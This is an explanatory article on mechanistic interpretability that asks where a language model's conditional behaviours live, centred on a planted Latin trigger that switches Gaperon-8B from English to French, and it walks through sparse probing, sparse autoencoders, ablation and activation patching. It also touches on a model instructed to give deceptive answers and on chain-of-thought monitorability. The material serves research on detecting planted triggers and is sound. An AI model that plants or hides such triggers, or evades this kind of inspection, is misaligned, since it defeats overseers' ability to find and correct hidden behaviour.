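# Are a language model's conditional behaviours located in single neurons, directions or circuits?

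## What is a conditional behaviour, and what would it mean to locate it?

Gaperon-8B is an open English-French language model with eight billion parameters. Given the beginning of an English text, it normally continues in English, but if that text ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, it continues in French. Nathan Godey and colleagues, who describe the model in *Gaperon* (2025), planted the phrase in its training data, and the phrase works in 98.9% of cases. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one training sample, which begins in English with software to "store and analyze large volumes". The Latin phrase follows, and the sentence ends in French with "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle".

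The switch to French is a conditional behaviour, meaning an output pattern that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The Latin phrase is its trigger, the specific input that sets it off. Many conditional behaviours have no planted trigger. For example, a chatbot declines a question about a person it has no information on, or refuses a harmful request. Even grammar fits the definition, since a model writes "are" after a plural subject and "is" after a singular one. Researchers often use planted triggers because they can control the condition. A language switch is also harmless and easy to measure, as Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*.

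The Latin phrase consists of nine tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The condition depends on the order of these tokens as well as their presence. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled them, only 12% of prompts tipped towards French, compared with 98% when the phrase was intact. Whatever detects the phrase inside the network must therefore be sensitive to token order.

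Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know which parts of the model produce such a switch. Their answers include a single neuron, a single direction in the space of activations, and a circuit of many parts. To compare these answers, we need to define a neuron, a direction and a circuit, and say what counts as producing the switch.

### The parts of a transformer

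Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Gaperon-8B), and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Gaperon-8B). Each layer reads from the vector and adds to it, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

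Because the stream is a sum, the final scores, or logits, are a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as one contribution from each component plus one from the original token, leaving aside a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single part contributed to an answer. They can also measure a behaviour as a number. Kulumba and colleagues subtract the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones. The median difference is +5.5 with the Latin phrase and −0.7 without it.

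Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, transforms what the stream holds at each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. This is the only way a transformer moves information between positions, so nine Latin tokens can together influence the next word only if attention heads combine information from them.

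The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron has a vector of read weights, $w^{\text{in}}$, which it multiplies with the stream $x$ to get a single number. A simple non-linear function $g$, which in the classic design flattens negative values towards zero, turns that number into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector $w^{\text{out}}$, its write vector, to the stream, scaled by the activation. The output of the whole block is the sum over its neurons $u$:

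$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

A neuron's read weights detect a pattern, and its write vector is what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. In newer model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the activation is the product of two such readings. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) therefore defines a neuron as one entry of that product, just before the write step.

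The function $g$ is also the reason to think that single neurons might be meaningful. Without it, one could rotate the vector of activations in any way and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the model's output, so no axis would be special. Because $g$ acts on each entry separately, a rotation generally can't be undone this way, which makes training somewhat more likely to line properties up with neurons. No such function acts on the residual stream itself, so there is little reason to expect its 4,096 entries to be meaningful one by one.

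### Directions, latents and circuits

A combination of entries may still be meaningful. A direction is a line in activation space along which some property is encoded. We read it by projecting the stream onto it, which gives one number per position. Kulumba and colleagues computed a direction for language from pairs of French and English sentences. They subtracted the English activations from the French ones in each pair, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one.

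Every neuron's write vector gives a direction, but most directions match no neuron's write vector, and many neurons push the stream along any given direction. A direction has no read weights or activation function. It is a way of measuring the network's state rather than a part of the network. A researcher can add a multiple of the direction to the stream, which is called steering, or subtract whatever the stream contains along it.

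Choosing directions by hand requires knowing what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that finds candidates by itself. Researchers train it on recorded activations to rewrite each vector $x$ as a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

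There are far more latents in $a$ than entries in $x$, but training keeps most latents at zero for any one input. Like a neuron, a latent has read weights (in the encoder), an activation and a write vector (in the decoder). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the detecting side and the decoder as the generating side, and gives a reason not to assume that the encoder's weights cleanly represent the property they detect.

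A latent differs from a neuron in that the model never computes it when it runs. The rebuilt vector only approximates the original, and the dictionary is one of several that would have worked. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that quite different sparse dictionaries can reach similar scores on the training objective. A latent that fires on the Latin phrase is therefore indirect evidence about the model.

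A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons or latents, with the same unit at two token positions counting as two nodes, and its edges represent causal influence. A circuit may itself consist of neurons, so it is not an alternative to the neuron in the way a direction is. Identifying a circuit adds a claim about the routes of influence between components, for instance that a certain head affects the output through a certain neuron.

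### Detecting, carrying and producing

Kulumba and colleagues observe that for any output that depends on a trigger, the network has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers, and redirect the output at the end. A detector is a component whose activation shows whether the condition holds. A carrier is a component that holds the signal between detection and output. A component is a driver if changing its activation changes the behaviour.

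In Gaperon-8B, different parts of the network do these jobs. By their account, attention heads scattered over a few early layers assemble the phrase at the last token position, the signal then travels through the middle of the network, and the MLP in the very last layer converts it into French. The behaviour's location therefore depends on whether one means recognising the phrase or producing French. Lasnier and colleagues, who studied the same model and phrase, singled out attention heads in layers 27 and 30, far above those early heads. The two papers would contradict each other if there could be only one set of "trigger heads", but they are compatible if the early heads detect the phrase and the late ones help to set the output language.

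A single component can both detect a condition and affect the output. A neuron detects the condition through its read weights and affects the output through its write vector, but it may do only one of these well. It may fire on exactly the right inputs but write something that later layers hardly use, or it may affect the output strongly but fire on many kinds of input. Sparse autoencoder latents vary in the same way, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts them by whether they are more sensitive to analysing the input or to affecting the output. A label such as "the French latent" doesn't show whether its discoverer tested what activates the latent or how the latent affects the output.

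### Five claims about one component

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for locating a behaviour. Researchers must find a site where an intervention "reliably and selectively" changes how the cue affects the answer. The behaviour in that study, a change of answer when the prompt contained a hint from an authority, was robust and detectable from the final answer alone. The researchers ran seven tests in which they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and the results were negative overall. Evidently, a conditional behaviour can be real without having a compact site that anyone has found.

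Most reports of a location claim less than this, and it is often unclear how much less. At least five claims are in play.

The component may simply *respond* to the condition, meaning that its activation differs when the condition holds. Such a component is a detector, and the evidence for it is a correlation. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses the information, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

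A component is *sufficient* if activating it alone produces the behaviour when the condition is absent. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) identifies one such driver in Qwen3-4B, a neuron in layer 25 that switches the output from English to Chinese when its write vector is added to the residual stream at a suitable strength. The experiment cannot show whether this neuron plays any part when the model answers an ordinary Chinese prompt in Chinese.

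A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two components can make the model switch to French by itself. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the model switches only if four components act together.

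A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being *specific* to it. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the residual stream at the last token position, at any of the layers they tried, the French signal almost vanished. But the model computes every next token from that position, so it needs the position for any output, not just French, and the corruption sometimes left it producing nonsense. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are more specific to the French trigger, but not entirely. Of the ten that matter most for the trigger in the 8B model, five are also among the ten that matter most for ordinary French.

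Yavuz tested the specificity of neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had to pick the right capital city from two options. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on *other* capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were almost constant from question to question. The model's answer depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

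Finally, a component may be the *only* one that does the job. People tend to take phrases like "the refusal direction" to mean this, and it is the hardest of the five to establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that even when a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusal, the model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified.

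A second experiment by Yavuz suggests how common alternatives are. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. When Yavuz overwrote the activations of twelve neurons with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the preferred answer shifted from Scar to Simba. Across three small models, this worked on 28 of 32 questions, and never with random neurons. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so all of them could be tested. In one model, overwriting four neurons was enough to make Simba the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each shift the preference, as measured by logits rather than generated text. Although a question about a film is not a planted trigger, a paper that reported only the full group of twelve would invite the same misreading.

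A behaviour is also hard to locate when it depends on a chain of components. Suppose one component activates a second, which activates a third, which produces French. Removing any of them stops the French, and artificially activating any of them produces it. Each component is therefore necessary and sufficient, but the behaviour isn't located in any of them if its location has to be a single place that carries out the whole process.

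Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Still, it is a good reason to check which of the five claims the evidence for any location bears on.

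### Why single units seemed likely, and why superposition casts doubt on them

The hope of finding one cell for one concept is older than language models. Neuroscientists of the 1960s and 1970s proposed "gnostic" cells and face cells to explain how the brain recognises objects, and the best-known later example is a cell that responds to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Hu and colleagues recount how the field moved on to population coding, in which many cells carry the information jointly, and how research on artificial networks followed a similar course. Early studies found single units that detected objects in images, and single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Later work found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, though some of the interpretable units had a causal role.

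The theoretical reason to doubt that each feature has its own neuron is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a form of compression. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features as arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. When only the first feature is active, projecting onto the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero then recovers the right answer exactly. When two features are active at once, both of their readings drop to 0.5. The scheme causes little error as long as features seldom occur together, and spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

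Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the neuron along the first arrow reacts to all three features. In a real network, such a neuron responds to several unrelated things, so changing its activation to affect one disturbs the others. Experiments on toy models suggest that the most common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer ones share. Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of superposition in the early layers of large models. If these models follow the same pattern as the toy models, a Latin phrase that makes up a tiny part of the training text is unlikely to have its own neuron.

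That argument is about what to expect, and it does not show that neurons are the wrong place to look. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output, after the write step, where no axis is special. Using the activations before that step made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Around 200 neurons, a tiny fraction of the network but many more than one, then accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

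## How are components that detect a condition found?

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, nearly 460,000 in all. That is too many to inspect one by one, so the search for a detector has to begin with a filter that takes little compute. In May 2023, Gurnee and colleagues worked out a procedure that later searches still build on. They chose over 100 features of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech or a person's occupation, and looked for neurons that respond to each one. They searched seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

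### From two sets of text to a few neurons

The researcher starts with two sets of inputs, one in which the condition holds and one in which it doesn't. The sets should otherwise be as alike as possible, because the search can pick out neurons that respond to some other difference. The researcher then runs the model on both sets and records every neuron's activation. When the condition applies to a whole passage, such as being in French, Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging loses some detail, because a neuron that fires only on French nouns can have a high average, just like one that fires on all French words.

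The next step is to rank the neurons. The simplest score for a neuron $u$ with activation $a_u$ is the difference between its average activations in the two sets:

$$\Delta_u = \mathbb{E}[a_u \mid \text{condition}] - \mathbb{E}[a_u \mid \text{no condition}]$$

A neuron with a large difference, positive or negative, is a candidate. But this score is calculated for each neuron separately, so ten neurons that respond to the same thing may rank above one that would add new information.

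Gurnee and colleagues therefore use the ranking only to shorten the list. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the condition holds. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. It multiplies the activation of each neuron in its set $S$ by a weight $c_u$, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{condition}) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{u \in S} c_u a_u\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

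A probe limited to $k = 1$ neuron is a threshold on that neuron. Limiting the number of neurons matters because a probe that uses a whole layer can combine thousands of weak signals, which makes its accuracy poor evidence about where the model encodes the condition.

The hard part is choosing the $k$ neurons, because there are so many possible groups. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 103 million pairs of neurons and 490 billion triples. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best group on the shortened list. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained it, repeating until $k$ were left. Other groups may work almost as well as the best one, because neurons can be strongly correlated. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), 19 of the 22 neurons that probes selected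 as signs of hallucination correlate strongly with other units.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on text that played no part in the selection. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really meet the condition, and recall is the share of inputs meeting the condition that the probe flags. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ as the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

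Precision and recall are useful separately as well as combined in $F_1$. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the condition, or to several things. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for instance, one neuron fires on every passive verb but also on prepositions next to passive verbs. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron responds to something narrower than the condition, as with another neuron in that model that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones.

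### The choice of negative examples

When searching for a neuron that detects a condition, the negative examples have to include near misses. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the inputs are all names, some of politicians and some of other people, a neuron for political topics in general will do very well, because none of the negatives are political. If the negatives are random words instead, a neuron for people in general will do well, because few random words refer to people. The negatives therefore need to include both people who aren't politicians and political text that isn't about a politician.

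A search for whatever detects the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B would need negative examples that resemble the phrase. If the negatives were ordinary English text, a neuron that fires on any Latin would look like a perfect detector. Adding other Latin phrases would rule that neuron out, but not one that fires on the right nine tokens in any order. Ruling out the second neuron would require shuffled copies of the phrase, which seldom make the model produce French. Likewise, a search for latents that fire on people the model knows about needs invented names among its negatives.

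Even a large random sample can contain too few examples of similar text to show that a neuron also responds to it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an $F_1$ above 0.95. But when they counted its activations over raw text, fewer than half were on such titles. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare in a random sample of negative examples to affect the score much.

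Well-chosen negative examples (inputs without the condition) help to establish what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that linear probes can detect many properties even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### A neuron for French

The clearest single-neuron detectors in the Pythia models respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language, its programming language or its origin in the US Patent Office. Gurnee and colleagues call them context neurons and found them mostly in the middle layers. One fires on French text. To check that it didn't respond only to French nouns, they recorded its activation on every token instead of averaging over passages. It fires on French tokens generally and on little else.

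They also compared neurons' responses to the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. Such context neurons may help the model distinguish between uses of a token that look identical. This role would also explain why a language has its own neuron. The language of a passage matters for nearly every prediction in it and occurs together with many other features, so sharing a neuron would cause frequent errors.

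Gurnee and colleagues then set the French-detecting neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, loss on French text rose by 8%, while loss on other languages barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, zeroing one neuron raised French loss by only 0.2%. A neuron in the large model can therefore be an excellent detector of French even though removing it barely affects the model's predictions. This may be because large models can divide a broad feature among several narrower neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues suspect happens with text in capital letters.

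The evidence that this neuron responds only to French is strong but not conclusive. It also fires on French names in English text, and whether this counts as an error depends on how "French" is defined. It might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of manageable size.

To find the components that detect the Latin phrase triggering Gaperon-8B's switch to French, researchers have to record activations before the first French word. If they recorded them later, they would probably find neurons that respond to the French already written.

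### Three neurons for "social security"

A model processes "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds. For negative examples, they used word pairs that share only one word with the compound, such as "social" followed by a word other than "security". On this dataset, many single neurons separated a compound from its negative examples almost perfectly.

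On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many different, unrelated word sequences. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", a fragment of "International Covenant", so its firing alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

Several neurons that each respond to many inputs can together identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues picked three neurons from one layer that all fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire on pairs containing only one of the two words. Each neuron also fires on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but those inputs differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 2, while an unrelated phrase gives one neuron 4 and the others 0. No threshold on that one neuron will pick out "social security", but the sums are 6 and 4, so a threshold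 of 5 on the sum will. In the real model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

Word sequences are well suited to superposition because only one two-word sequence can end at a given position, so the features for two different sequences are never active at once. A planted phrase is also a word sequence, so a search for its detector may well find several neurons that each respond to many other things.

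The "social security" case is good evidence for superposition in a real language model, but not proof. A condition may also need several neurons because each covers only some of its instances. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each respond to a single sport, so a probe for athletes in general would have to combine them. However, only one of those neurons fires for any given athlete, whereas all three neurons in this case fire on "social security". Shi and colleagues note that each of the three may instead respond to some finer property, with only "social security" having all of these properties. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, and nobody counted the features.

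A model's design may affect how many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. *The Expert Strikes Back* applies sparse probes to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. Neurons in these models respond to fewer unrelated things than those in ordinary models, especially when each token uses a smaller share of the blocks.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

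A quick and popular way to label a neuron is to list the inputs that activate it most strongly. For any of the three "social security" neurons, the phrase could be missing from this list because other inputs activate the neuron more. The list could also make a neuron's behaviour look much more consistent than it is. When Gurnee and colleagues measured the "prime factors" neuron's activation on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only that list would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

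People also find patterns where there may be none. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators read lists of the sentences that scored highest on one entry of BERT's activation vector. They saw a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 82% for randomly chosen directions and 14% for random sets of sentences. A convincing list therefore shows little about whether a unit has a meaningful role in the model. Recent tools such as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) and *NeuronScope* (2026) produce several descriptions for one unit instead of a single label. A more basic precaution is to count how many weak and moderate activations also fit the label.

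### Searching without labels

Sparse probing finds only conditions that someone has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only a layer's activations on a large body of text, often hundreds of millions of tokens. Some versions keep most latents at zero by penalising the sum of their activations, and others by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest. After training, every latent is a candidate detector, and a person or another language model tries to describe what activates it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists public collections of trained autoencoders for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families, so researchers often don't need to train their own.

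When the condition is known in advance, researchers can rank latents as they rank neurons. The Qwen team (2026) did this in *Qwen-Scope* for toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. They scored each latent by the share of toxic texts on which it fired at least once, minus the same share for clean texts. They then chose one to ten latents from a layer and flagged a new text if any of them fired. On English, this rule reached an $F_1$ above 0.90 in both Qwen models they tested, and using more than a very few latents added little.

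Latents chosen on English also worked fairly well on Russian and French, but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic, so "toxic text" is too broad a label for what they detect. Half of the test texts were toxic, which makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On a balanced test, its precision is 90%. Triggers usually appear in far fewer than 1% of texts, but even if 1% of texts were toxic, the detector would flag 90 toxic texts and 990 clean ones out of every 10,000, and its precision would be about 8%.

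Shi and colleagues collect several results suggesting that latents can be poor detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. In models trained to play chess, the best latents scored 0.48 on a measure of how well they detect facts about the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The models clearly encoded these facts, but the autoencoders had no good latents for many of them. So the lack of a latent for a condition is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

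A latent that tracks a concept well may not be one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. The best single latent for a concept scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 after full training. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track a given concept reasonably well.

### Splitting and absorption

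Treating a sparse autoencoder latent as the model's detector for one condition is risky, partly because of splitting, in which several narrow latents take the place of one general latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of punctuation, where the dictionary may contain a latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. Each narrow latent has high precision but low recall as a detector of punctuation. Larger dictionaries split more, so the number of latents for a condition depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

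Splitting may not reflect anything in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary with two. A dictionary that is too small may instead merge conditions that often occur together.

Absorption is harder to spot. It occurs when a general latent fails to fire on certain cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent that fires on female names such as "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.

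The training objective can reward this, as Chanin and colleagues showed with a small construction that Shi and colleagues reproduce. To apply it to spelling, suppose every word beginning with S adds a vector $s$ to the activation, and the word "short" also adds a vector $t$. Then "sun" gives $s$ and "short" gives $s + t$. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Latent A is for words beginning with S, and latent B is for "short".

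| Dictionary | A reads | A writes | B reads | B writes | On "sun" | On "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $s$ | $s$ | $t$ | $t$ | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 |
| Absorbing | $s - t$ | $s$ | $t$ | $s + t$ | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, but the absorbing one uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, so a penalty on activity favours it. Since $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular, this example has no superposition. The gap in latent A comes from how the autoencoder was trained, not from the model.

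Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an $F_1$ of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", while a latent for that word did. They then asked the model to spell and set latents to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" latent cut the model's preference for the right first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The "short" latent therefore also carried the information that the word begins with S. Across many dictionaries, they estimated average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger dictionaries. That figure covers only first letters and depends on thresholds they set by hand.

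A latent's top examples can't establish that one latent detects one condition, because they can all be correct even if the latent misses a whole class of cases. For instance, a latent for Latin text might not fire on a planted Latin phrase if the dictionary has a separate latent for that phrase. Testing the latent's recall on varied inputs can reveal such gaps.

Changes to how autoencoders are trained can partly fix this problem. A "Matryoshka" autoencoder has to rebuild the activations from a small part of its dictionary as well as from the whole, so its general latents can't omit the cases that more specialised latents cover. According to Shi and colleagues, this lowered the absorption score for first letters in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 and slightly reduced accuracy. On board-game models, where the right answers are known, it had no clear advantage over other designs. *C²R* (2026) instead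 adds a training penalty for spreading one feature over several latents.

### Groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues count splitting and absorption among the reasons to return to studying neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied neurons without using labels. On ten million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron affects the predicted token. They then looked for groups of neurons that appeared together in these records more often than expected by chance. This method selects neurons for their estimated effect as well as for when they fire.

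One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, favours words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues found 20,339 prompts on which the full group that the search returned passed their tests of importance. Of these prompts, 99.7% end in the article "an", a figure analogous to precision. To check recall, they zeroed the six neurons on 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", which substantially changed most of the predictions. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so a search for a single indispensable neuron would have missed this group.

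Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on larger groups, or on groups that the search missed. The search covers only the last token of a prompt, so it can't trace a phrase that the model pieces together over several positions. It also connects two neurons only if they appear together on at least five prompts. A secret trigger would rarely occur in ordinary text, so such a search is unlikely to find its detector unless someone already knows the phrase and adds it to the prompts.

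## How is a component shown to cause the behaviour?

Removing a good detector may change very little, as with the neuron for French in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Changing good detectors can also have unexpected effects. For example, in *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for direct answers to maths problems and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they computed a direction from its average output on problems the model got wrong to its average on problems the model got right. Many heads carried information about whether the answer would be correct.

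If these heads controlled correctness, pushing them along their directions should raise accuracy. Inference-time intervention, an older method, pushes the heads from which a probe best predicts correctness. When Dutta and colleagues applied it to the best eight heads, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 fairly hard problems, but rose from 66.8% to 73.8% on easier word problems. So how well a head predicted correctness was a poor guide to the effect of pushing it.

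Dutta and colleagues instead chose heads by how much steering them would favour the tokens that tend to open correct answers. Steering eight of these heads raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 45.0%, while steering random heads from the same part of the network gave 41.1%. The most typical opening of a correct answer was "To", as in "To find the total", and steering made the model work through the problem before answering. These heads may therefore control whether the model shows its working, even though the researchers used correctness labels to find them.

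Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a similar comparison with sparse autoencoder latents. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give deceptive answers about factual statements and used a probe to decode truthfulness from its activations. They ranked latents by how closely their write vectors matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top latents were on both lists. Removing 54 shared latents flipped 27% of answers, and removing 16 flipped 13%. Removing latents that were only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used to choose the latents, where removing shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

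A probe can also miss a signal that affects the output. Kulumba and colleagues found that in some middle layers of Gaperon-8B, probes for French classify text with the Latin trigger as English, even though corrupting the last position in those layers stops the switch to French. To find out what a component does, researchers have to change its activation and measure the output.

### Ablation

In an intervention, a researcher runs the model as usual but overwrites a component's activation, and all later layers compute with the new value. Ablation is one such intervention, and its result depends on what replaces the original activation.

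Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0. This is simple, but zero is not usually a special value for the network. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on ordinary English and 6 after a trigger. Setting it to zero removes the increase of 1 that depends on the trigger, but also the baseline of 5, which later layers may need to process any text.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. In this example the average is about 5, so only the part that depends on the trigger disappears. But the average may be a value that the model never produces. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all texts and at 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value that later layers have never received. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zeros and means take a model too far from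 activations that could occur.

Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's activation with its activation from a run on another input. The neuron in the last example would then be set to 0 or 10. The model produces both values in normal runs, though the copied value may not fit with the rest of the current run.

The other input determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Activations from an Italian version of the prompt change only the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark. In Gaperon-8B, activations from a prompt without any Latin would remove everything about the trigger, while activations from a shuffled trigger would remove only what depends on token order. Different ablations can give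 very different results. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities mattered when they were set to zero but not when they were given their values from other capital questions.

### Activation patching

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, which copies activations between a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, and a corrupt run, where it does not. The researcher saves the activations from one run, repeats the other with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how much the output changes.

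When the copied activation comes from the clean run, the result is usually reported as recovery. With LD as the logit difference, for example between French and English tokens,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupt run, and copying one head's clean activation into the corrupt run raises the difference to 1. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 50%.

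A researcher who only counted which language wins would credit this head with the entire switch, because French is already ahead of English at a logit difference of 1. Probabilities can mislead too. If there are only two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the first answer from 27% to 73% when the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the logit difference for this reason. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like a recovery, so they advise checking the individual logits as well.

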